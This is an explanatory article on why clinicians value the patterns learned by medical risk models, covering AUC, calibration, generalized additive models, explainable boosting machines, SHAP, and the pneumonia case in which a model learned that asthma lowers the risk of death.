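# Model explanations in medicine: why clinicians value the patterns a model uncovers as much as its predictive accuracy

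## What a clinical risk model offers besides its prediction

A clinical risk model is a statistical model that uses recorded data to estimate the probability of a health outcome for a patient. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who are likely to die, develop a complication or be readmitted within a month of discharge, and doctors weigh the estimates when they decide on treatment. To produce the estimates, a model learns how outcomes vary with patients' characteristics, such as how the risk of death changes with age or a blood test result. Many researchers and clinicians argue that these learned patterns matter as much as the accuracy of the estimates, and sometimes more. A pattern can reveal a dangerous error in the model or a fault in the records behind it, and occasionally a weakness in how hospitals treat people.

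### From a table of patients to a risk estimate

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

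*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The data are tabular, with a row for each patient and a column for each of 46 features, including age, a history of asthma, heart rate, the level of urea nitrogen in the blood and findings from a chest X-ray. Each column means something by itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such tables with raw data such as images, where a single pixel is of no use on its own.

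A modeller fits the model to one part of the table, the training set, and measures its performance on patients kept aside, the test set. Without that separation a model could score well by memorising its cases. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the remaining 4,352. Five invented patients show what a test set looks like once the model has supplied its estimates:

| Patient | Age | Breaths per minute | Asthma | Estimated risk of death | Outcome |
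|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 36 | no | 30% | died |
| B | 71 | 24 | no | 8% | died |
| C | 79 | 30 | no | 10% | survived |
| D | 52 | 22 | yes | 5% | survived |
| E | 34 | 20 | no | 2% | survived |

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Here, the two patients who died (A and B) and the three who survived (C, D and E) make six pairs. The model ranks A above all three survivors, and B above D and E but below C, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. On the real pneumonia data, logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that adds up weighted features, reached 0.843, and the best model Caruana and colleagues tried reached 0.857.

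AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. If every risk in the table were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, although patient A would appear to face a 3% risk of death. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal this error. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10% each, about 20 of them should die; if 40 die, the model has underestimated the risk by half. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, warn that a model which ranks patients well can still mislead clinicians with probabilities that are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Conversely, a model that assigned every pneumonia patient the average risk of 10.86% would be well calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to admit, with an AUC of 0.5.

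Many risk models add contributions in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Log-odds can take any value, so a model can sum any number of contributions and convert the total back to a probability. Adding probabilities directly can give a total above 100%, as with 70% plus 40%. A 10% risk has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, and log-odds of −2.197. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.718 and raises the risk to 23%. The same addition raises a 50% risk to 73%.

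### A number for one patient, and patterns about patients in general

A clinical risk model gives an emergency doctor a prediction for one patient, but it also contains a general description of how risk varies across patients. In the best pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, age contributes −0.27 to the log-odds of death for patients under 50, nothing at about 70, and +0.35 at 86. The model's predicted odds of death are therefore almost twice as high for an 86-year-old as for a 45-year-old who is alike in every other recorded respect, leaving aside a few terms that combine age with another feature. Clinicians can read this pattern, check it against medical knowledge or disagree with it without considering a particular patient.

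Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named two goals of data analysis: to predict future responses and to gain information about how nature connects the responses to the inputs. Most statisticians, 98% by his estimate, assumed that a particular kind of random process had generated their data, fitted a model of that process and drew conclusions from its coefficients. The rest treated the process as unknown and judged an algorithm by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman belonged to this minority but still considered information a goal. Biostatistician friends had told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression, and he expected doctors to choose interpretability over accuracy if they could have only one. He thought it was a mistake to frame the question as a choice between the two, because the goal is accurate information, and a complicated model may provide more of it.

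In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Brad Efron replied that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. A post office needs only correct predictions from a program that reads handwritten addresses, but a physician who studies survival in hepatitis also hopes to understand the disease.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, drew the lines more finely. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test hypotheses about causes. Predictive modelling applies a model or an algorithm in order to predict new observations. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of the data compactly, without a causal theory and without forecasting as its aim. The purposes pull apart even on the same dataset, and Shmueli uses a standard decomposition of the expected squared error on a new case to show why:

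expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

The first term is noise in the outcome Y that no model can remove. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form. The last term measures how much the fitted model f̂ would change with a different sample. Someone testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible, so that the model represents the theory faithfully. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, and may accept a model with the wrong form if it varies less from sample to sample. A false model can therefore predict better than the true one, so a model that predicts well may still have the causes wrong.

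The patterns in a clinical risk model are descriptions in Shmueli's sense, recording which features go together with which outcomes. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalled a first impression that Breiman, without using the word "cause", was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process behind the data. The two are easy to confuse in medicine. When researchers speak of "explaining" a risk model, they nearly always mean showing how the model arrived at its output, not why patients fall ill. Caruana and colleagues leave it to human experts to infer the causes behind the associations a model has found.

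### Transparent models, black boxes and post hoc explanations

How easily a person can read the patterns depends on the model. A transparent model is one whose whole calculation a person can inspect and follow, such as a short decision tree or an additive model, which sums one separately learned curve per feature. Other writers call such models interpretable, intelligible or "glass-box". *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) used "glass-box" to introduce the idea to clinicians in interviews. A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complex for a person to follow, such as a large neural network or a combination of a thousand decision trees. Rudin and colleagues also apply the label to proprietary formulas, however simple, because outsiders cannot see them.

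A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after a black-box model has made its prediction. SHAP, a popular method, splits a patient's estimate into contributions from each feature. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10%, this patient's is 15%, and SHAP attributes +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. Other methods plot how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies, so a black box can yield something that looks much like a pattern. But *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) points out that a post hoc method does not expose the mechanism that produced the estimate, and Bektaş and Gönen caution that its approximations can be inconsistent or misleading. In a criminal justice example cited by Rudin and colleagues, journalists at ProPublica built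 an approximation of COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting reoffending, found that race mattered in the approximation, and wrongly inferred that race must matter in the same way in COMPAS itself.

### The argument in five premises

The case for looking at patterns rests on five premises. An invented hospital makes them easier to follow.

1. Medical data record the effects of care as well as the effects of disease. Suppose that 30% of pneumonia patients with some condition X would die under ordinary care. The hospital gives all of them intensive care, and only 5% die. Among its other patients, who receive ordinary care, 10% die. The hospital's records contain the 5% and the 10%; the 30% appears nowhere. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, make the general point that the risk visible in real-world data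 combines a patient's underlying risk with the effect of whatever doctors did about it.

2. A model can fit such data accurately and still mislead a treatment decision. From these records a model learns that X lowers the log-odds of death by about 0.75. As a forecast of what happens under present practice, that is correct. If the hospital then used the forecast to choose whom to send home, patients with X would be among the first to go, and 30% of them would die. Asthma played the part of X in the real pneumonia data. *Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* (2023) raises a similar worry about SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk score: some of the people behind its data were probably taking preventive drugs already, so the score may miss patients who would benefit from statins.

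3. Testing on similar data does not expose the error. The patients in the hospital's test set received the same care as those in its training set, so they too die at rates of 5% and 10%, and the model's AUC and calibration both look good. Caruana (2017) put the point to an audience as a puzzle: a model trained on a million patients has an AUC of 0.95 on its test set, so is it safe to use? Caruana's answer was no, not until a human expert can understand and edit it. The statistician David Cox had made the broader objection in reply to Breiman, observing that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those that produced the data. An experiment on intensive-care records in *Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* shows what a change of conditions can do. A model that had learned to predict death from data on the whole hospital stay did markedly worse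 when it received only data from before treatment, which is all a doctor has when choosing a treatment.

4. Clinicians who see the patterns can catch the error or learn from it. A doctor who reads that X protects people from dying of pneumonia will probably object, and in a transparent model a modeller can then remove or redraw the offending term. The doctor might also conclude that intensive care works remarkably well for patients with X, and ask who else should receive it. Seeing the patterns need not make anyone trust the model. Rudin and colleagues stress that an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and that they may decide against.

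5. Transparency costs little accuracy. This was far from obvious in the 1990s, when a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the pneumonia datasets and logistic regression only 0.77. Rudin and colleagues now maintain that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, and that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A recent comparison on cardiovascular screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), reports an AUC of 0.8430 for a transparent additive model and 0.8440 for TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many tables.

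The argument fails if clinicians overlook the odd pattern even when a model displays it plainly. It is also weaker if a better test could reveal the same danger, such as a closely supervised trial in which doctors act on the model's advice. Even a hospital that fully accepts the danger could prefer a black-box model if the transparent one missed many more of the patients who go on to die.

### Three claims of rising strength

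People who accept these premises draw different conclusions from them. The most modest is that patterns matter as a safety check: someone with medical knowledge should read what a model has learned before it is used in patient care. For this purpose, a pattern need not be interesting, or even true of patients in general, as long as reading it helps someone find a fault. Caruana and colleagues call verification and debuggability "as important as accuracy" in applications such as healthcare.

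A bolder claim is that a risk model is also a tool for studying medicine, and that a strange curve may be worth publishing even if no hospital ever uses the model's predictions. Lengerich and colleagues use models this way when they search risk curves for signs that doctors begin a treatment too late. Shmueli also counts the discovery of possible new causal mechanisms among the scientific uses of predictive modelling. A pattern used as a finding must meet a much higher standard than one used for a safety check, because it has to reflect something about patients or their care, not an accident of the sample or the algorithm.

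The strongest claim is that the patterns a model uncovers matter more than its accuracy. Researchers on the pneumonia project of the 1990s acted as if this were true when they judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression, knowing that its AUC was lower. Breiman expected doctors to make the same choice. But the claim affects which model a hospital chooses only when patterns and accuracy conflict. When a transparent model predicts as well as a black box, the hospital can choose it without deciding which matters more.

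## How an additive model shows the patterns it has learned

Logistic regression, which the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s preferred to their neural networks, is one of the simplest models that shows its patterns. In log-odds, it is a weighted sum of the features:

log(p/(1−p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If the weight on age is 0.03, every extra year adds 0.03 to the log-odds of death, whether the patient is turning 31 or 91. That number describes the whole pattern for age because the pattern is a straight line. Many medical relationships are not straight lines. In a patient with pneumonia, body temperatures of 33°C and 41°C are both worrying, and a straight line cannot show risk rising at both extremes.

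The usual remedy is to cut a feature into ranges and give each range its own weight. Medical experts on the pneumonia project divided age into ten ranges, from 18–39 up to 89 and over. This works, but somebody has to choose the boundaries in advance. When Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the experts' ranges instead of the original measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### From weights to curves

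A generalized additive model (GAM) learns the shape of each relationship from the data. It replaces each weighted feature with a function:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome. For an outcome coded as 1 (died) or 0 (survived), that is the probability of death. The link function g converts this probability to log-odds, b is a baseline, and fⱼ is the shape function for feature j, a curve that can bend in any way. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To work out a patient's risk, a person reads the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds the heights to b and converts the total to a probability. The graphs and the baseline therefore make up the whole model.

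A sum of separate curves cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, illustrate the idea with the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The first part seems to tie x₁ and x₃ together, but it equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃, which two separate curves can represent exactly. The product x₂x₃ is a true interaction. Raising x₂ by one adds x₃ to the result, so no single curve for x₂ is right for everybody. Lou and colleagues therefore add terms for selected pairs of features:

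g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A heat map can show a pair term, with one feature on each axis and colour for the log-odds. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) shows such maps for a neural-network version of the model, trained to predict death in intensive care. One map combines age with bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver or bile ducts are not working properly. The single-feature curves already add risk for old age and for bilirubin above 2. For patients with bilirubin above 2, the heat map adds some further risk at ages 18 to 70 and subtracts risk for those over 80, whose risk the two curves together would overstate.

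### Why each term averages zero

The curves in an additive model can be moved up or down without changing any prediction, as long as the shifts cancel out. For example, adding 5 to the whole curve for age and subtracting 5 from the whole curve for heart rate changes no prediction, but the new age graph would make every patient seem to be in grave danger. To prevent this, Caruana and colleagues subtract each term's average over the training patients and add that average to the baseline. The graph is then above zero where a feature's value raises the patient's risk compared with the baseline, and below zero where it lowers the risk.

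Centring also lets a modeller delete one term without adjusting the others, because removing a curve that averages zero doesn't change the mean log-odds. If the heart-rate curve averaged +0.5, deleting it would lower patients' log-odds by 0.5 on average, and the model would predict too few deaths.

Caruana and colleagues' statement that removing a term introduces no bias is exactly true only for log-odds. If the baseline risk is 10% and a term adds 0.3 to the log-odds for half the patients and subtracts 0.3 for the other half, the average risk is 10.3% with the term and 10% without it. The difference grows with the strength of the term, so a modeller who removes a strong term should check calibration again.

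Deleting a feature from a finished model leaves every other graph unchanged. Retraining without that feature will change the curves for correlated features, because the new model can use them to recover some of the deleted pattern.

Pair terms bring back a similar ambiguity, since part of the effect of age could sit in either the age curve or the heat map of age and bilirubin. Chang and colleagues use a procedure called purification, which moves as much as possible into the single-feature curves, so that the heat map shows only what those curves cannot.

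### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many tiny decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in InterpretML, a free software package described in their paper of the same name. With the current default settings for classification, listed in InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, training runs roughly as follows.

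1. The program sorts the values of each feature into at most 1,024 bins, sets aside 15% of the training patients as a check and starts with every curve flat at zero.
2. It takes one feature, say age, and compares the recorded outcomes with the model's current predictions. It looks for the cut in age that best separates patients whose risk the model puts too low from patients whose risk it puts too high. The result is a tree with two leaves, perhaps "under 67" and "67 or over", and a correction for each.
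3. It multiplies the corrections by a learning rate of 0.015 and adds them to the age curve. If the tree would raise the log-odds of older patients by 0.4, the curve rises by 0.006.
4. It updates the predictions and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it keeps going until the predictions for the patients set aside stop improving.
5. It adds up all the trees for each feature. However many there are, their sum is a staircase with one height per bin, which the finished model uses as a lookup table.

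The small steps and the rotation matter when features overlap, as "admissions in the last six months" and "admissions in the last year" do. If the program made full corrections, it would attribute most of the two features' shared effect to whichever came first, and the graphs would depend on the order of the columns. Small steps let both curves develop together. Nori and colleagues give these reasons for the design.

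The software now mixes full sweeps through the features with "greedy" steps, which update whichever feature is expected to improve the model most. It used to follow a strict rotation, but in GitHub's *Some hyperparameter questions*, a developer of the package explains that this tended to overfit some features and underfit others. At the current default ratio, a model with 100 features takes 1,000 greedy steps for every full sweep of 100 steps. The developer suspects that some of the jaggedness in older EBM graphs came from overfitting late in training, so it is worth checking which version produced a published graph.

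To put error bars on the curves, the program trains the model on resampled versions of the data, 14 by default, and averages the results. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds for their pneumonia model and drew bars one standard deviation above and below the average. They chose the standard deviation over the narrower standard error because this kind of resampling understates the variance of complex models. The bars show how much a curve changes with the sample, but a curve can also be unreliable in other ways.

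The program adds the pair terms last. It freezes the single-feature curves and searches the residuals, the errors that remain, for signs of interaction. The search is large, since 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 3,956 features form 7.8 million, so Lou and colleagues devised a shortcut called FAST. For each pair, FAST splits each feature's range at one point, which divides the patients into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries all the possible cuts and records how much the best combination reduces the squared error. The reduction is small when two features don't interact, because their curves have already captured what each contributes alone. The program then fits terms to the residuals for the pairs with the largest reductions.

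On artificial data with 10,000 cases and 11 true pairs, FAST took about ten seconds and ranked ten of the true pairs at the top. A rival method found all 11 but needed almost a week. But in a harder test with 100 features, FAST ranked pairs well only when it had about a million cases, far more than most hospitals can supply. Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If x₆ closely follows x₁, a true interaction between x₁ and x₂ will make x₂ and x₆ look like a pair. Lou and colleagues found that the weight of such a false pair shrank quickly during training.

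By default, InterpretML adds three pairs per feature, which would mean 138 heat maps for the 46 pneumonia features. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues had ten pairs. InterpretML's documentation recommends choosing the number based on how much people should be able to read, and suggests starting with too many pairs and dropping the weaker ones.

### Jumps that a smooth curve misses

Statisticians traditionally built GAMs from splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. The fitting procedure penalises sharp bends so that the curve does not follow noise in the data. This suits smooth relationships, but medical records contain abrupt changes.

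Chang and colleagues found an artifact of filling in missing values in their intensive-care data. The PF ratio measures how well a patient's lungs oxygenate the blood, and doctors often skip the test for healthier patients. The researchers had filled each gap with the average value, 332, which placed many low-risk patients at exactly that point. The tree-based and neural models both showed a sharp drop in risk at 332. Trees need only two cuts to make such a drop, one on either side of the value. The spline could not change that sharply and showed a broad dip between about 300 and 600 instead. A doctor might mistake the broad dip for a physiological effect, but would have reason to question a drop at a single value.

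The difference had little effect on accuracy. On these data, the EBM without pair terms had an AUC of 0.835 and the spline model 0.825, each with a standard deviation of 0.011. The two models performed about equally well across the eight medium-sized datasets in the comparison. Jumps can also be spurious. Caruana and colleagues attribute a fall in pneumonia risk after age 100 to overfitting, because they had very few patients that old.

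The EBM software gives missing values their own bin, so it does not need to fill gaps with averages. However, its standard graphs leave that bin out. According to InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, users get a warning that to see the whole model, they must either recode missing values as an extreme number such as −1000 or look up the bin's score by hand. Hospitals run more tests on patients who look sicker, so the score for "not measured" may be one of the more informative parts of the pattern.

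### Reading a readmission model with 4,456 terms

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through in one sitting. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals with unusually high readmission rates face financial penalties, because a quick return can mean the patient was discharged too early or had poor follow-up care. The researchers trained the model on data from 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. About 9% of patients (8.91%) were readmitted. Each patient had 3,956 features, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays.

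| Method | AUC for 30-day readmission |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.7671 |
| GAM, single-feature curves only | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.7833 |
| LogitBoost (a sum of many decision trees) | 0.7835 |

The GAM with pair terms came within 0.0002 of the best black box. Its individual curves are as easy to read as those of the pneumonia model, and some have shapes that a single weight could not represent. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many of the people with that many visits are dialysis patients, who come in once or twice a week and get their regular care at those visits. Age matters very little here. Its curve dips to −0.04 for newborns up to two months old, rises slightly above zero for infants of 3 to 15 months and reaches only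 +0.03 at 90 and over, which multiplies the odds by 1.03.

The model's 4,456 graphs are too many to study one by one, so Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. They report that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, and they print the top six for three patients. The first, with a predicted risk of 93%, had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The third had a typical risk of 8.7%, and the largest of that patient's six terms was only 0.07.

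The second patient had a predicted risk of 92.64% and had received six drugs during the last stay, all of which suggest aggressive cancer treatment. The table starts with the log-odds of the base rate, ln(0.0891/0.9109) = −2.325, and adds the drugs' printed scores one at a time.

| Drug | Use | Score | Risk after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (base rate) | | | 8.9% |
| Prednisone | steroid that suppresses the immune system | 0.3334 | 12.0% |
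| Etoposide | chemotherapy | 0.3144 | 15.8% |
| Mesna | given alongside chemotherapy | 0.2536 | 19.4% |
| Doxorubicin | chemotherapy | 0.2451 | 23.5% |
| Dexamethasone | steroid that suppresses the immune system | 0.2102 | 27.5% |
| Ondansetron | relieves nausea from chemotherapy | 0.1830 | 31.3% |

The six terms' scores sum to 1.5397, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7 (e^1.5397 = 4.66), from 0.098 to 0.456. Caruana and colleagues write that these terms "triple the odds", but tripling would take a sum of only 1.10. The patient's probability of readmission rises by a factor of about 3.5.

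The six drug terms account for a little under a third of the roughly 4.86 in log-odds needed to move from 8.9% to 92.64%, and the remaining terms account for the rest. A doctor who sees only the top of the list knows what kind of patient this is but does not have the whole calculation. The scores also make more sense as a group than individually. A drug for nausea does not send people back to hospital, so its score of 0.18 presumably reflects the chemotherapy that made it necessary.

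### SHAP and the centred curve

A list of contributions for one patient is also what SHAP produces for a black-box model. It borrows a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a team. Imagine the players arriving one by one in random order, and credit each with the amount by which the team's winnings rise on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. In SHAP the players are the patient's features and the winnings are the model's output. For a model with d features, the value for feature i is

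φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S take this patient's values and the rest take values drawn from the data. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random ordering.

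According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this is the only way to divide the credit that has these four properties. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average one. Interchangeable features get equal shares, and a feature that never affects the output gets zero. If two models are added together, each feature's contribution to the combined model is the sum of its contributions to the two.

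In a GAM without pair terms, adding feature i to any set S replaces the average height of its curve with the height at the patient's value. The second bracket in the formula therefore always equals fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ], and so does the average over all sets. Because centring has already made E[fᵢ] zero, the SHAP value is the height of the curve. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved that this holds even when the features are correlated, provided that SHAP fills in the absent features independently of the known ones, as in the definition above. They also ran a standard SHAP program on a trained GAM, and its values fell almost exactly on the model's curve. The result applies to outputs in log-odds but not to probabilities, because the model is no longer a sum on the probability scale.

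For a model with interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg showed what happens to the remainder:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

SHAP gives each feature a single number that includes half of every two-way interaction the feature takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. That number doesn't show how much of it came from interactions. To illustrate why this matters, the table gives the outputs of two invented models, in log-odds relative to the average. Half of all patients take drug A and half, independently, take drug B.

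| Patient takes | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both drugs | +1 | +1 |
| only one of them | 0 | −1 |
| neither | −1 | +1 |

For a patient who takes both drugs, SHAP gives +0.5 to each drug under either model. But if the patient stops taking drug B, the predicted log-odds fall by 1 under Model 1 and by 2 under Model 2. Model 1 is a GAM, so its two curves would show its behaviour in full, while a heat map would show at once that Model 2 is pure interaction. A feature can even receive a SHAP value of zero while taking part in several strong interactions whose effects cancel.

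The problem is less severe when an analyst plots SHAP values for many patients at once. For a black box with interactions, the points scatter around a curve, so the analyst can at least see that other features are involved. Bordt and von Luxburg also extend the method to report interactions separately. With enough terms, their version describes any model exactly, but the number of terms doubles with each added feature, and they could not estimate seven-way interactions precisely with a reasonable amount of data. Even ordinary SHAP values are hard to compute exactly, because the formula covers every combination of features, about 70 trillion for the 46 in the pneumonia data. Programs therefore use approximations or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

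*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor may want to know how the prediction would change if the patient's blood pressure changed. A single SHAP value does not show this, even for a model without interactions, because it is one point on a curve that the doctor does not see. If the curve is jagged, a patient with almost the same blood pressure could have a very different value. The paper proposes that whoever supplies the explanation should also state how stable it is and which conclusions it supports. With a GAM, the doctor can look at the curve itself to see how the prediction changes with blood pressure.

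### Point scores and rule lists

A point score is a transparent model far smaller than a GAM. It gives a few whole-number points for each finding, and a table converts the total into a risk. It is also an additive model, but each of its curves has only a few steps, with whole-number heights. Rudin and colleagues note that such scores are popular in medicine because people can memorise them.

Small models are usually somewhat less accurate. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, compared an EBM with SAPS II, an established point score for how ill an intensive-care patient is. Both predicted which patients at a German university hospital would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. The EBM used 67 features, and a team including two senior physicians had already deleted the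 curves they found problematic. It had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.607 for SAPS II. The comparison slightly disadvantages SAPS II because its designers intended it to predict deaths in hospital, not readmissions.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Here is an invented example for predicting readmission: if the patient has had four or more admissions in three months, the risk is 40%; otherwise, if the patient is having chemotherapy, 25%; otherwise, 6%. Rudin and colleagues recommend rule lists and decision trees for categorical data with complicated interactions, and GAMs for continuous measurements and large collections of medical records. Rule lists are easy to follow but harder to repair than GAMs, because each rule applies only to patients who match none of the earlier rules. Deleting the first rule in this example would lower the predicted risk for frequently admitted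 patients to 25% if they are having chemotherapy and 6% if they are not.

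## Why an accurate model can be unsafe: pneumonia and asthma

In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh compared several methods of predicting patients' risk. One method learned if-then rules, and one of its rules is the best-known example of a dangerous pattern in a clinical risk model. The rule exposed an error that the most accurate model, a neural network, had very likely learned too.

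### The rule that asthma lowers risk

The project set out to save money without harming patients, since hospital treatment for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as treatment at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as simple enough for a doctor to work through on paper. The clinicians on the project set a limit of about 1% on deaths among the patients a model labelled low-risk. One set of rules met this limit on the test data. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 had died.

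The neural networks predicted best and were strong candidates for a clinical trial. Then, as Caruana and colleagues tell it, the rule learner came up with this:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

The rule means that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would expect the opposite, because asthma already makes it harder to breathe, but the pattern was in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The rule linked the lower risk to asthma, although the treatment had caused it. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that lowered their risk.

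The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks must have found it too. They could have corrected it by retraining the networks without asthmatics or without the asthma feature, or by recording every asthmatic as a death, although that last option would have confused intensive treatment with dying. They were worried about the errors they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy protects people from pneumonia. Nobody could read the networks to find out, so the team went ahead with logistic regression. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

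### How far the published record supports the story

This account dates from 2015, about twenty years after the events. Rich Caruana had helped to train the project's models as a graduate student and is an author of both papers that compare them. The first, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), tested eight methods on the 14,199 patients. It mentions neither the asthma rule nor a decision against the neural network, but it does confirm that the network, with about 600 weights, was hard to inspect and hard to correct with medical knowledge. The rules were also hard to read. The paper's rule sets had between 90 and 427 rules, so whoever noticed the one about asthma probably had to find it among many others.

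The accuracy that the team gave up was smaller than the usual figures suggest. Those AUCs, 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, match the second paper, by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which covers a different group of 2,287 patients. The models in that study predicted "dire outcomes", which include severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. The researchers trained each model several times, on more and more patients:

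| Patients used for training | Neural network | Rules | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| 800 | 0.862 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression did much worse with the most data than with half as much. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the way they selected its variables was the cause, and that with a different selection the gap might have been nearer 0.03 than 0.09. The rule learner, whose rules anyone could read, reached 0.851 with 35 rules, and its difference from the network was not statistically significant. Asthma does not seem to be among the 22 variables in those rules, so the famous asthma rule probably came from the larger dataset. On the 14,199 patients, the methods' results were even closer. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

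The 2005 paper concludes that researchers should look for the most accurate models they can build. It estimates that following the neural network's advice would reduce admissions from 59.2% of patients to 42.6% and save the United States about $1.48 billion a year. The estimate assumes that hospital patients would have done as well at home if the network had recommended it, which the asthma story calls into question. Following the network's advice would have meant treating 394 of the 686 test patients at home, including 132 who had actually been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how those 132 would have fared at home.

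In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used data from the 14,199 patients to derive a rule, based on a logistic regression model, that sorts people into five risk classes.

The explanation for the asthma pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds a second cause, that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner, and a later interview in the North Carolina Medical Journal also mentions early care. A third possible cause is that doctors were cautious and admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia. Because the database contained only admitted patients, the asthmatics in it would then have been less ill than the others to begin with.

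How dangerous the model was depends on why asthmatics with pneumonia had a low death rate. If intensive care was the reason, an asthmatic sent home would lose all of the protection. If asthmatics arrived earlier or less ill, they would keep some of their advantage at home. The published analyses do not separate these causes, so a hospital could not safely assume the less dangerous one.

### The pattern reappears in 2015

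Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with newer methods, keeping the original division into training and test sets.

| Method | AUC for death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM, single-feature curves only | 0.8542 |
| GAM with ten pair terms | 0.8576 |

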